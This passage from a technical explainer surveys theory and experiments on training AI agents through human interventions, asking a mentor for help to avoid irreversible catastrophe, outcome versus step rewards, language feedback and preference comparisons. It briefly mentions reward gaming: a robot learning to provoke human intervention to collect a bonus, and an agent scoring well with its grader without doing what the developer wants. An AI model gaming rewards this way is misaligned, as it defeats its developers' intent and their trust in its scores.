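These results are encouraging, but the timing of real interventions is less informative than in the simulations. If people wait until progress stalls, the −1 penalty falls on a step that may come well after the mistake. Reinforcement learning can trace the penalty back to earlier steps, but this takes more data. A mistake that the human never notices earns 0, the same as a good action.

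Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give a bonus to the human's corrective actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, actions that lead to a bonus also gain value, so the robot would learn to get into trouble so that the human would step in. To prevent this, their method, Q-OIL, keeps a second value estimate without the bonus and uses it to judge what happens later in the run. Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50 percent higher than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

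### Choosing which failure to correct

A rule that reacts to one run at a time can use up the whole budget on one weakness. Suppose the coding agent fails 30 repairs, 20 because it misreads test logs and 10 because it uses the wrong build command. If the programmer corrects each failure as it comes up, her first few corrections may all be about test logs.

*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) collects a batch of failures before calling the expert. For each failed run, it finds the first point at which the policy's loss stays high for several steps. It records the relevant object's position and orientation, the object's distance from the gripper and how much of the run has passed. A clustering algorithm then groups failures with similar values. From the largest groups, *DISEIL* picks the most severe, with a penalty for groups that resemble ones it has already addressed.

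A language model proposes a starting position for the next demonstration. The software rejects positions that the robot can't reach or that the policy already handles. The expert demonstrates the task from the chosen position, and the policy is retrained.

With 20 added demonstrations, DISEIL had the highest average success rate in all ten settings (five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of observation), tying in one. Its lead over the best alternative averaged 2.8 percentage points and never exceeded 5.6. In the three settings where the researchers varied the number of added demonstrations, the average lead was 9.1 points with 10 and 2.8 with 40. It makes sense that the lead was smaller with more demonstrations, because even a careless selection will eventually cover most weaknesses.

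The grouping seems to matter more than the language models. When the researchers replaced the grouping with a rule that always corrects the failure with the highest loss, success fell by 4.4 points on average, although they ran this test only once in each of three settings. Khanal and colleagues also note that most of the experts were programs, that the grouping used exact object positions from the simulator, and that the budget counted demonstrations, not the expert's time. Each of DISEIL's demonstrations may take longer than a typical takeover because it starts earlier in the task.

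### How many questions are enough

In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor chooses the number of requests for help in advance. Theorists have worked out how many questions an agent needs to ask to reach a given level of performance. In selective sampling, the learner predicts the expert's answer and asks only when the prediction is too uncertain.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) proves such bounds for an expert whose answers are noisy. The number of questions depends on the eluder dimension of the model class, which roughly measures how many times a learner that fits all the earlier situations can still be wrong about a new one. It also depends on how often the optimal policy reaches states with a small margin, where the best answer is so close to the alternatives that identifying it takes many noisy answers. The bounds don't depend on how often the learner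 or the noisy expert reaches these states.

The coding agent would then need to ask far fewer questions during a repair with two difficult choices than during one with 40, even if both take 50 turns. But a bound on the total number of mistakes gives little assurance of safety if a single mistake can be fatal.

### When a mistake can't be undone

DISEIL asks for help only after a group of failures, and RLIF learns from the actions that made a human step in. Neither method is acceptable if one wrong command can erase a company's only copy of its data. In earlier bounds, the possibility of such an error makes the recoverability term as large as the reward range.

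Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that never gets a fresh start, so all its decisions form one trajectory of length H. In each step, it can act or ask a mentor, who shows the action she would take. Each action has a probability p_t of avoiding catastrophe in that step, provided none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product

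p₁ · p₂ · … · p_H

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. It never observes these probabilities, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. At 99.999 percent per step, that chance rises to 99 percent. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step tend to zero, but here the total added risk must tend to zero. This added risk is the regret in this model, defined as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

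Plaut and colleagues also assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies an action the mentor chose in a different state, the added risk is at most a constant c times the distance between the two states. Without some assumption of this kind, the agent could not use the mentor's action in one state to infer what is safe in another.

Even with this assumption, the worst-case regret in general tends to 1 as H grows if the number of questions grows more slowly than H. The agent therefore has to keep asking at some constant rate, or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

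The proof divides the possible states, which are the numbers from 0 to 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with c = 1. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent guesses in about 900,000 steps and is wrong in about 450,000 of them. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but over all of them the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

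### Asking in unfamiliar states

The negative result relies on a mentor whose behavior can follow a separate rule in every section. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can make both its regret and its rate of questions tend to zero as H grows if the mentor's policy instead belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard online model. That model is a prediction game like the one in DAgger's proof. The learner sees the right answer each time, and a class is learnable if the learner can make its rate of mistakes tend to zero.

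Learnability here means a limit on how many different patterns of answers the policies in the class can produce. The formal condition is a finite Littlestone dimension if an adversary can choose every state, but a finite VC dimension is enough if some randomness keeps the states from concentrating on a few hard cases.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method, Hedge, with a safety check. Like NAIL, Hedge weights the candidate policies by how well they match the expert's answers. It picks a policy according to these weights to propose each action. It also occasionally asks the expert a question at random to keep learning.

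Before the agent carries out an action, it looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If this state is too far away, the agent asks for help. For example, an agent that wants to delete a folder must have seen the mentor delete something in a similar state. Similar states in which the mentor only read files don't count.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm each can do. If one number describes the state and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps allow about 100 mistakes, each with an added risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total added risk of about 1 percent. The agent would ask roughly 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps.

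*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so no agent can find out which is which by trial and error without risking permanently low reward.

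Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a good policy only in the states the agent itself reaches. An agent in Hell has no regret by that measure, because no action there would help. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and act separately. By this measure, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven loses almost all the available reward.

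The same kind of algorithm solves this problem. If the agent's deviations from the mentor add only a small probability q of ending up in worse states, and each step earns at most one unit of reward, the expected loss over H steps is about q · H. The average loss per step is therefore about q, which tends to zero as H grows.

### Whether the assumptions hold

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If she would eventually cause a catastrophe herself, an agent that matches her is no safer. She must also be available before the agent acts. A coding agent can wait overnight for an answer, but a car in traffic can't. In the model, she always gives the same answer in the same state, but a tired or distracted person may not.

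The distance between two states must also reflect how much they differ in danger. Deleting a test database and deleting a live one may look almost identical in a log, perhaps differing by one word in a file path. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous once it exceeds 3 millimeters. They say a good encoding would place the two sides of such a threshold far apart. The agent needs to know how far its current state is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know the encoding.

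That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which the researchers acknowledge is a major open problem. Practical methods are much cruder. HG-DAgger also measures how much several trained policies disagree, and uses their disagreement at the moments when the human took over to set a threshold for estimating which states are safe. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often when it started in states above the threshold, so the measure is informative. But a slightly higher threshold labeled dangerous parts of the road as safe. The theory also assumes that the agent sees the full state, whereas a coding agent may not know that a folder holds the only copy of something.

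The number of questions is another obstacle. In the 2025 result, the share of steps in which the agent asks falls roughly as

H^(−1/(2k + 2))

where k is how many numbers describe the state. For k = 1, halving the share takes 16 times as many steps. For k = 10, it takes about 4 million times as many, and after a million steps the agent would still ask about half the time, leaving out constants. Language models describe their inputs with thousands of numbers, so the formula offers them no practical relief unless far fewer of those numbers matter for safety. Part of the cost arises because the agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space with questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues expect that a set of demonstrations at the start could reduce it considerably.

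## Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

If a programmer repairs 80 percent of bugs, an agent that copies her perfectly will also repair 80 percent, so her skill limits what the agent can learn by imitation. Rewards don't have this limit, because a test suite checks whether a patch works, regardless of whether she would have written it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go by maximizing a simple reward.

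The bounds below therefore measure regret against the best policy, or the best one in a given class, rather than against the expert. If the best policy would repair 95 percent of bugs, a perfect copy of a programmer who repairs 80 percent has a regret of 0.15. The reward also has to measure what the developer wants, since an agent can learn to get high scores from its grader without doing what the developer wants.

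### How an agent learns from scores

The simplest method is called REINFORCE. As lecture slides from the University of Washington lay out, the agent completes a run with its current policy, software computes the reward, and training changes the policy's parameters in the direction

R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(a_h | s_h)

where R(τ) is the total reward of the run. The term ∇ log π(a_h | s_h) is the change in parameters that would make action a_h more probable in that state. A run with a high reward makes all its own actions more probable, and averaged over many runs these changes raise the expected reward.

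A popular variant for language models, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several attempts at the same task. It weights each attempt by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation (RLHF Book, *Lecture 4*). Suppose the coding agent attempts a repair ten times and passes the tests twice. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so every token in a passing attempt gets a weight of +2 and every token in a failing attempt gets −0.5.

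If all ten attempts fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) point out this weakness in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, all ten fail about 90 percent of the time.

The shared weight creates the problem of **credit assignment**, working out which actions caused the result. If a passing run opened the wrong file at turn 12 and recovered later, training reinforces that mistake as much as the edit that fixed the bug. Such errors average out, but slowly. If opening the right file raises the chance of a successful repair from 20 to 30 percent, it takes about 150 runs with each choice for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A step reward for turn 12 could reveal the better choice in a single run, but whoever assigns it has to know which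 file is right.

### Bits per attempt

A pass/fail score carries the most information when the agent can't predict it. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in bits is

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for p = 0.5 and 0.08 for p = 0.01. A success that had a 1 percent chance provides 6.6 bits when it finally comes, but the agent needs about 100 runs to get one, and each failure provides only about 0.01 bits.

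The following limits apply to one 50-turn repair, with ten sensible commands per turn and step rewards of +1, 0 or −1.

| Supervision | Most information per run |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, 1 percent chance of success | 0.08 bits |
| Outcome reward, 50 percent chance of success | 1 bit |
| Step reward for every turn | 79 bits |
| The expert's command for every turn | 166 bits |

Longer tasks widen the gap because a run still ends in a single score. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks at the limit of a model's abilities, which may take more than a million tokens per attempt. Even at a 50 percent success rate, the model then gets less than one bit of information per million tokens it generates. The essay estimates that pretraining, where a model learns to predict existing text, offers on the order of a million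 times as much information for the same amount of computation.

### Why fewer bits can be enough

Based on these numbers, reinforcement learning should hardly work on language models. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the method's continuing success a mystery for anyone who accepts the argument, as the post's author did at first.

One explanation is that most of the bits in a demonstration are irrelevant to the task. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* by severely limiting how much a model could change during training. They froze a 7-billion-parameter model and trained only a few added numbers that shift its weights in fixed directions. Thirteen of these numbers take up 26 bytes.

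Before training, the model solved 76 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised this to 91 percent and imitation of written solutions raised it to 83 percent. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and imitation reached 84 percent. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the performance of reinforcement learning.

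Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation has to store everything in a solution, including its wording and layout, because nothing marks the parts that matter. Similarly, many of the 166 bits in the programmer's demonstration may reflect her taste in search commands. A model trained with rewards writes several solutions to each problem. A turn of phrase unrelated to success appears about equally often in right and wrong solutions, so its effects cancel, while the effects of useful habits add up.

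The experiment measured the size of the update, not the number of labels, and imitation did better with updates of a million parameters or more. Morris and colleagues note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Before training, the model scored 76 percent on these problems in this experiment but 88 percent in another of their comparisons, so some of the gain may come from the test setup. But training 13 parameters also raised the model's average over six math benchmarks from 40 to 50 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7 billion.

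A count of bits also doesn't show whether people or software produced them. Outcome rewards take little human time only when a machine can check the outcome. The data set has 7,500 problems, and the model attempted each one four times in each of three passes. People had to supply 7,500 answers, and software compared the model's attempts with them to produce 90,000 scores. If a person had to spend ten minutes judging each attempt, 90,000 scores would take 15,000 hours.

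### Working out step rewards from recorded totals

**Offline** reinforcement learning trains an agent from a fixed collection of recorded runs, without running the agent. Jia and colleagues proved that one total score per run is nearly as good as a reward for each step, if the recorded runs have adequate coverage.

**Coverage** compares what the new policy would do with what the recordings contain. Let d^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a there, and let d^data(s, a) be the same probability for the policy that produced the recordings. The coverage coefficient is

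C = max d^π(s, a) / d^data(s, a)

over all states and actions. A value of 2 means that the recordings contain everything the new policy does at least half as often as it does it. A large value means that the new policy relies on actions that are rare in the recordings.

A stricter version compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. Suppose every run passes through the same 50 states, with two possible actions in each, and the recorded policy chose at random. A policy that always takes the first action has C = 2, but only one recorded run in 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, would match its whole trajectory. Earlier analyses of learning from totals often depended on the whole-trajectory measure.

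Jia and colleagues' method fits a reward for every state and action so that the rewards along each recorded run add up to its total. It then fills in the missing step rewards and hands the data to any offline algorithm designed for them. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in judging a policy with the fitted rewards is at most of order

H^1.5 · √( C · log M / n )

where n is the number of runs and M is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which has to be correct.

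This is surprising because errors can cancel within a total. A fitted reward function could overrate an action at turn 3 by half a point and underrate one at turn 40 by the same amount. Every recorded run with both actions would still have the right total, but a policy that takes only the first action would look better than it is.

The proof shows that such cancellation can't be widespread if different routes lead to the same states. Suppose two routes to one state are both common in the recordings, and the fitted rewards overrate one by half a point and underrate the other by the same amount. What the agent does from that state onward doesn't depend on how it got there, so the rest of the run can't cancel both errors. Some totals would be wrong, and the fitting procedure would reject that reward function. At common states, the accumulated error must therefore be about the same for every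 route. Errors can still go undetected at rare states, but C limits how often the new policy goes there.

A coding agent's state includes its whole history, so two runs that diverge never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models treated token by token, coverage of states and actions becomes essentially the same as coverage of trajectories. The coverage coefficient C can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. Standard guarantees for step rewards also contain C, so adding step labels to the recordings wouldn't restore a useful bound.

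### The extra factor of the horizon

Jia and colleagues left open how many factors of H the missing step rewards cost. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, settled this in June 2026. If each step can earn up to one unit, they proved that about

H⁴ · C / ε²

recorded runs are enough for a regret of ε, and that no method can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. The known lower bound for step rewards is H³/ε², so the difference is one factor of H.

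A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. Ren and Xie's worst case is a chain of H steps, with a single state and two actions at each step. Suppose the better action earns a small amount Δ more on average. The score only has to be right on average, so it could be either 0 or H for the whole run. Detecting a difference of Δ when scores vary by around H takes about (H/Δ)² runs. An agent that chooses the worse action at every step loses H · Δ on average, so keeping that loss to ε requires detecting differences of Δ = ε/H, which takes about H⁴/ε² runs.

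If the agent is allowed to lose 10 percent of the largest possible total reward, the two formulas give the following numbers of runs, ignoring constants and coverage.

| Steps per run | Outcome rewards | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 25 million | 50,000 |

However, step rewards require someone to score every step. Both columns come to 250,000 scores in the first row and 25 million in the second. If scoring one step takes a person as long as checking one outcome, scoring steps would save them no time, though the agent would need far fewer runs.

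### When every step has to be right

These results assume that the total is a sum of step rewards, so that a run with 49 good steps out of 50 earns nearly full marks. Ren and Xie also studied tasks in which a run succeeds only if every single step does. They proved that an offline learner may then need on the order of 2^H runs, even with C at most 2. Their bound puts the expected regret at no less than

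¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

To get this below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 recorded runs for 20 steps and about 280 trillion for 50 steps.

This happens because the recorded policy chooses between two actions at random. Almost every run contains a mistake and fails, and a failure with one wrong step looks the same as a failure with 30. Step rewards would show the right action at every step after a few runs.

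A software repair is less extreme, since many sequences of commands lead to a working patch and the agent can undo many of its mistakes. A trained agent is also much more reliable than a coin toss. If it has a 95 percent chance of getting each of 50 necessary steps right, it succeeds in 7.7 percent of runs, which is enough to learn from. Over 500 steps, the same agent would succeed in about seven of every trillion runs. Even with a 99 percent chance at each step, it would succeed in only 0.7 percent of runs. Outcome rewards can therefore stay practical on longer tasks only if the agent becomes more reliable per step as the tasks get longer, or if the developer first trains it on shorter tasks or demonstrations.

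### Learning while exploring

An agent that can practice can visit the states it knows least about instead of relying on recorded runs. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome rewards are enough in this setting if the problem has low **coverability**. Coverability, written C_cov, is the coverage coefficient of the best possible data set for covering every policy the agent might consider. It is a property of the problem, and the agent doesn't need to have such data. In a problem with 100 states and 10 actions, C_cov is at most 1,000, because data spread evenly over all 1,000 state-action combinations has a coverage coefficient of at most 1,000 for any policy.

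With totals between 0 and 1, the agent needs about

C_cov · H³ / ε²

runs, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. This is within a factor of about H of a comparable bound for step rewards. The candidates must include the true rewards and values, and they must satisfy a further technical condition called completeness. Chen and colleagues also extend the bound to comparisons, as Jia and colleagues and Ren and Xie do with their offline results.

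The algorithm picks the combination of step rewards and values with the highest predicted total reward among those that fit the data reasonably well, then tries the resulting policy. In each round it makes H runs. It follows the new policy for one step in the first run, two steps in the second and so on, and finishes each run with a fixed reference policy. Switching at different points helps it separate the contributions of different steps.

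A two-step example by Chen and colleagues shows that fitting the rewards first and choosing a policy afterwards can fail. The first step always earns 0.20. At the second step, action A earns 0.20 and action B earns 0.19. An agent that has tried only B has seen a total of 0.39. That total fits equally well if the first step earns nothing, A earns 0.38 and B earns 0.39. An agent that settles on this false explanation will keep choosing B and never discover the mistake. The algorithm does try A, because under the true explanation A would bring the total to 0.40. With step rewards, a single run would rule out the false explanation.

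The loss here is only 0.01, but another two-step problem that Chen and colleagues constructed has a much larger gap. A hidden direction v in a d-dimensional space determines the rewards, and the agent's first action is to pick a direction a. The step rewards are

first step: ⅓ · [ 1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + bonus ]

second step: ⅓ · [ 1 − ⟨a, v⟩ ]

where ⟨a, v⟩ measures how closely the two directions agree, and the agent gets the bonus only if it picks v itself. Each step reward reveals how close the guess was, so about d²/ε² runs are enough to find v. In the total, the two terms with ⟨a, v⟩ cancel. Every wrong guess earns 2/3 on average, whether it was close or far off, and the agent can only try one direction after another. For d = 200, the construction allows about 4 × 10¹⁷ directions, while d²/ε² is 4 million for a regret of 0.1.

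This doesn't contradict the favorable bound, because coverability is enormous here. Each direction is a different first action, and no data set can contain all of them often. Step rewards make the problem easy only because they follow a simple formula, and adding them up destroys that structure. Step and outcome rewards are therefore close in the number of runs they need when a modest data set could cover everything the agent might do. Outcome rewards can need exponentially more runs when success depends on finding one of a vast number of actions.

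### Making step rewards from outcomes

Developers can also use computation to produce step rewards. To judge the agent's command at turn 12, they save the computer's state just after the command, let the agent finish the repair many times from there, and count how often the tests pass. If the tests pass in 60 percent of these continuations, compared with 40 percent when the agent continues from just before turn 12, the command has an **advantage** of 0.2.

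Jia and colleagues proved that when advantages are used as step rewards, a policy that maximizes their sum also maximizes the original reward, whichever policy produces the continuations. They also proved that using the success rates themselves as step rewards can lead the agent to a worse policy.

An agent repairing code might face two decisions, the first being whether to edit the old function or write a new one. If it edits the old function, the repair succeeds 90 percent of the time whatever it does next. If it writes a new one, one of its next two choices always succeeds and the other always fails. The policy that produces the continuations chooses between the options with equal probability at both decisions, so it succeeds 90 percent of the time after editing, 50 percent after writing a new function, and 70 percent overall.

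| Plan | True success rate | Sum of success rates | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the old function | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Write a new one, then choose correctly | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |

Adding up success rates gives the edit a higher total because it counts the chance of success again at every decision. Adding up advantages counts only the change at each decision, and adding the policy's original success rate of 70 percent to that sum gives exactly the true success rates.

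These step rewards need no human time if the tests are automatic, but they need a lot of computation. Running ten continuations from every turn of one 50-turn run requires 500 partial runs. The developer must also be able to restore the state at any turn, which is easy with a code repository but much harder with a physical robot.

### Feedback richer than a score

When a repair fails, the test suite usually prints which test failed and where the program stopped. A reviewer might add that the agent edited the wrong function. A pass/fail reward discards this information. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculated how much such feedback can help in a simple puzzle. The agent has to find a hidden sequence of H steps, with K options for each step. They measured difficulty as roughly the longest series of attempts in which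 the feedback on earlier attempts can still leave the agent unsure about the next one.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty, up to constants | 50 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | K^H | 10⁵⁰ |
| Position of the first wrong step | K · H | 500 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | H | 50 |
| The complete right sequence | constant | about 1 |

Once the reviewer marks turn 12 as the first mistake, the agent can keep the first eleven commands and try the other options there. This turns one search through 10⁵⁰ sequences into 50 searches through ten commands each. If the reviewer also supplies the right command, the agent doesn't need to search.

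A demonstration works best here because the puzzle has one fixed answer, which the agent only has to repeat, whereas a coding agent has to repair bugs it has never seen. The theory also requires that the agent interpret the feedback correctly and that the feedback be right on average. Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues proved that feedback can't make learning harder, by their measure, if it distinguishes at least as much as the reward does. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies this result to training that combines written critiques with numerical scores. Xu and colleagues caution that their measure is not a lower bound, since it can be infinite for a problem that one comment would solve.

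Agrawal and colleagues developed DistIL, a training method that turns rich feedback into guidance for every token. After the agent makes an attempt, the same model serves as a teacher by taking the attempt and the error log or comment as input. At each point in the attempt, training moves the agent's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's, which take the feedback into account. As in DAgger, the teacher provides guidance at states the agent itself reached. DistIL can also learn from samples of the teacher's output without its probabilities, so a human expert could serve as the teacher instead.

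A better teacher doesn't automatically improve the student. Suppose there are three possible patches: a full fix worth 1, a partial fix worth 0.5 and a useless patch worth 0.

| | Full fix | Partial fix | Useless patch | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0.41 |
| Teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |

Some earlier methods minimize the reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalizes the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't. In this example, a small idealized step of this kind takes probability from the partial fix. About 85 percent of it goes to the useless patch, which the student already produced more often than the full fix, so the expected reward falls. DistIL instead maximizes the probability that the student gives to the teacher's choices. The same kind of step moves the student straight toward the teacher. About three-quarters of the probability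 goes to the full fix, so the expected reward rises. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the expected reward improves in this way under standard assumptions about small steps.

DistIL also assigns credit differently from the earlier methods, which adjust each token only according to the disagreement between teacher and student at that token. If the agent opens the wrong file at turn 12, but the teacher and student disagree only about the edit at turn 20, the earlier methods correct only the edit. DistIL uses that later disagreement to adjust the choice of file too. In a two-step problem built to show the difference, local updates ended with an expected reward of 1/3, while updates that included later disagreement reached 2/5.

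In experiments on science questions, programming and hard math problems, DistIL outperformed GRPO and the earlier methods that learn from feedback. On science questions, it generally did better throughout training than a reverse-KL method, whose biology results fell sharply after about 100 steps.

All of this assumes that the feedback makes the teacher at least as good as the student. An error message that points to the wrong file could make the teacher worse. Some kinds of feedback also take more of people's time than others. An execution trace comes with every test run, but a reviewer who needs 20 seconds per turn spends about 17 minutes reading a 50-turn repair before she can write a one-line comment.

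## Comparisons between two attempts

The tests don't distinguish the patch that adds a special case for 29 February from the patch that corrects the leap-year rule. The programmer prefers the second patch, even if she couldn't say whether it deserves 7 points or 9. To train an agent on such judgments, theorists need a model of how her choices depend on the quality of the attempts.

### The Bradley–Terry model

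The standard choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every trajectory τ a total reward r(τ) that nobody observes. The overseer prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

σ( r(τ₁) − r(τ₂) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the special case is worth 2 and the corrected rule 3, the programmer picks the corrected rule with probability σ(1), or 73 percent. The probability would be the same if the patches were worth 12 and 13, so comparisons can reveal rewards only up to an additive constant. How consistently she chooses sets the unit of reward, since a difference of one unit always means she picks the better patch 73 percent of the time.

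Her answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, like a pass/fail score. The better the agent can predict her answer, the less information it carries.

| Difference in reward | Chance that she picks the better patch | Most information in one answer | Slope of the curve | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.25 | 16 |
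| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0.20 | 20 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.28 bits | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.06 bits | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0007 bits | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

The slope of the curve is the rate at which her choice probability changes with the difference in reward. When one patch is obviously better, the curve is almost flat. She gives nearly the same answers whether the difference is 5 or 10, so the agent can hardly tell how much better the patch is.

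### Turning comparisons into rewards

Two rewards always determine a preference, while a preference doesn't determine the rewards, so comparisons look like a much weaker signal. But Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from comparisons at little extra cost for a wide range of preference models. Their method puts an interface between the algorithm and the overseer:

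1. The agent acts at random for one run, and the interface stores this run as a fixed reference trajectory τ₀.
2. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit all the answers so far.
3. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new run τ, the interface checks how far the candidates disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they nearly agree, it returns that value without asking anyone.
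4. Otherwise, the overseer compares τ with τ₀ several times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and drops the candidates that don't fit.

If the new run wins 73 of 100 comparisons, for example, the curve gives a reward difference of about 1. The algorithm receives r(τ) − r(τ₀) instead of r(τ), but subtracting the same constant from every run's reward doesn't change which policy is best.

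To come within ε of the best policy's expected reward, the agent needs no more runs than it would with real rewards, as long as the algorithm tolerates small errors in them. The number of comparisons is about

d² / (α² · g²)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm tolerates, d is the eluder dimension of the candidate reward functions, and α is the smallest slope of the preference curve over all possible differences. The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula, because the interface stops asking once the candidates agree.

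In step 4, an error of 0.01 in the share of wins becomes an error of 0.01/α in the reward, where α is the slope. That is 0.05 units for a slope of 0.2 but about 220 units for a slope of 0.000045. To estimate rewards to within g, the interface has to estimate the share of wins to within α · g, which takes about 1/(α · g)² answers.

"Little extra cost" refers to the agent's practice, and the overseer may still have a lot to do. Ignoring constants, the bounds of Wang and colleagues come to roughly 500 comparisons per run for a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, in which she compares single actions. They adapted one algorithm to use comparisons directly, and this version needs far fewer when d is large. Step 4 also unrealistically treats repeated answers about the same pair as independent, whereas a programmer who has already compared two patches will probably repeat her answer.

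An agent may be unable to learn the best policy from an overseer who never makes a mistake. Suppose that a rewrite gives a full fix half the time and a useless patch otherwise, while a small edit always gives a partial fix. If the overseer always prefers a full fix to a partial one and a partial one to a useless one, her answers don't show whether the partial fix is worth more or less than half of the full one, so the agent can't know whether to rewrite or edit. Occasional mistakes would reveal how much the patches differ in value, because she makes more of them when two patches are close. Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify without such mistakes, and also when the learner doesn't know how their frequency depends on the difference in value.

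### When rewards span a wide range

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the smallest slope α is roughly e^(−R), where R is the reward range. Increasing R from 1 to 10 multiplies 1/α² by about 19 million. If each turn adds one unit to R, 1/α² is about 10⁴³ for 50 turns.

Pass/fail scoring doesn't necessarily avoid this, because the unit depends on how consistent the overseer is. If she prefers a working patch to a broken one 9,999 times out of 10,000, the range is already 9.2 units. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, a 2024 paper on choosing which comparisons to request, treats some dependence on the flattest part of the curve as unavoidable.

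Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, showed that the exponential growth in the number of comparisons is avoidable, and traced it to comparisons with a weak reference. An agent that acts at random almost never repairs anything, so a competent patch almost always beats its run. If that reference is worth 0 and two good patches are worth 8 and 9, the patches beat it in 99.97 and 99.99 percent of comparisons. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors takes about 41,000 comparisons for each patch, while comparing the patches with each other takes about 15.

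Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the reference as the agent improves. It trains a policy against a fixed opponent for a number of rounds, then makes the trained policy the next opponent. Even against a poor opponent, each stage improves the reward by at least a constant amount, so about R stages are enough. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is of order

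d · R⁷ · log M / ε²

where d is the number of features that determine her preferences and M is the number of candidate reward functions. This bound assumes that her choice probabilities are a linear function of known features, though Chen and colleagues also extend it to more general models. A seventh power is still steep. Without the other factors, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 22.

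They also tested the effect of the reference on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using another model to judge the answers. In one version, both answers in each comparison came from the current policy, while in the other, one came from the initial model. After three rounds of training, the two versions beat the initial model about equally often (91 and 89 percent of the time), but the version that used the initial model's answers in its comparisons earned much lower rewards. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO beat the initial model only slightly more often than a standard method did, in 73.3 percent of comparisons against 72.4 percent.

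Later algorithms follow the same approach. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in May 2026, describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by minimizing "preference regret", the difference between how often the best policy would beat the opponent and how often the agent does.

### Preferences that no reward function fits

If r(A) is above r(B) and r(B) is above r(C), then r(A) must be above r(C). People's preferences don't always follow this rule, as Wang and colleagues note with reference to experiments by Tversky in 1969. Groups can break it even if every member is consistent. Suppose three reviewers rank patches A, B and C as follows:

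| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | B | C |
| Reviewer 2 | B | C | A |
| Reviewer 3 | C | A | B |

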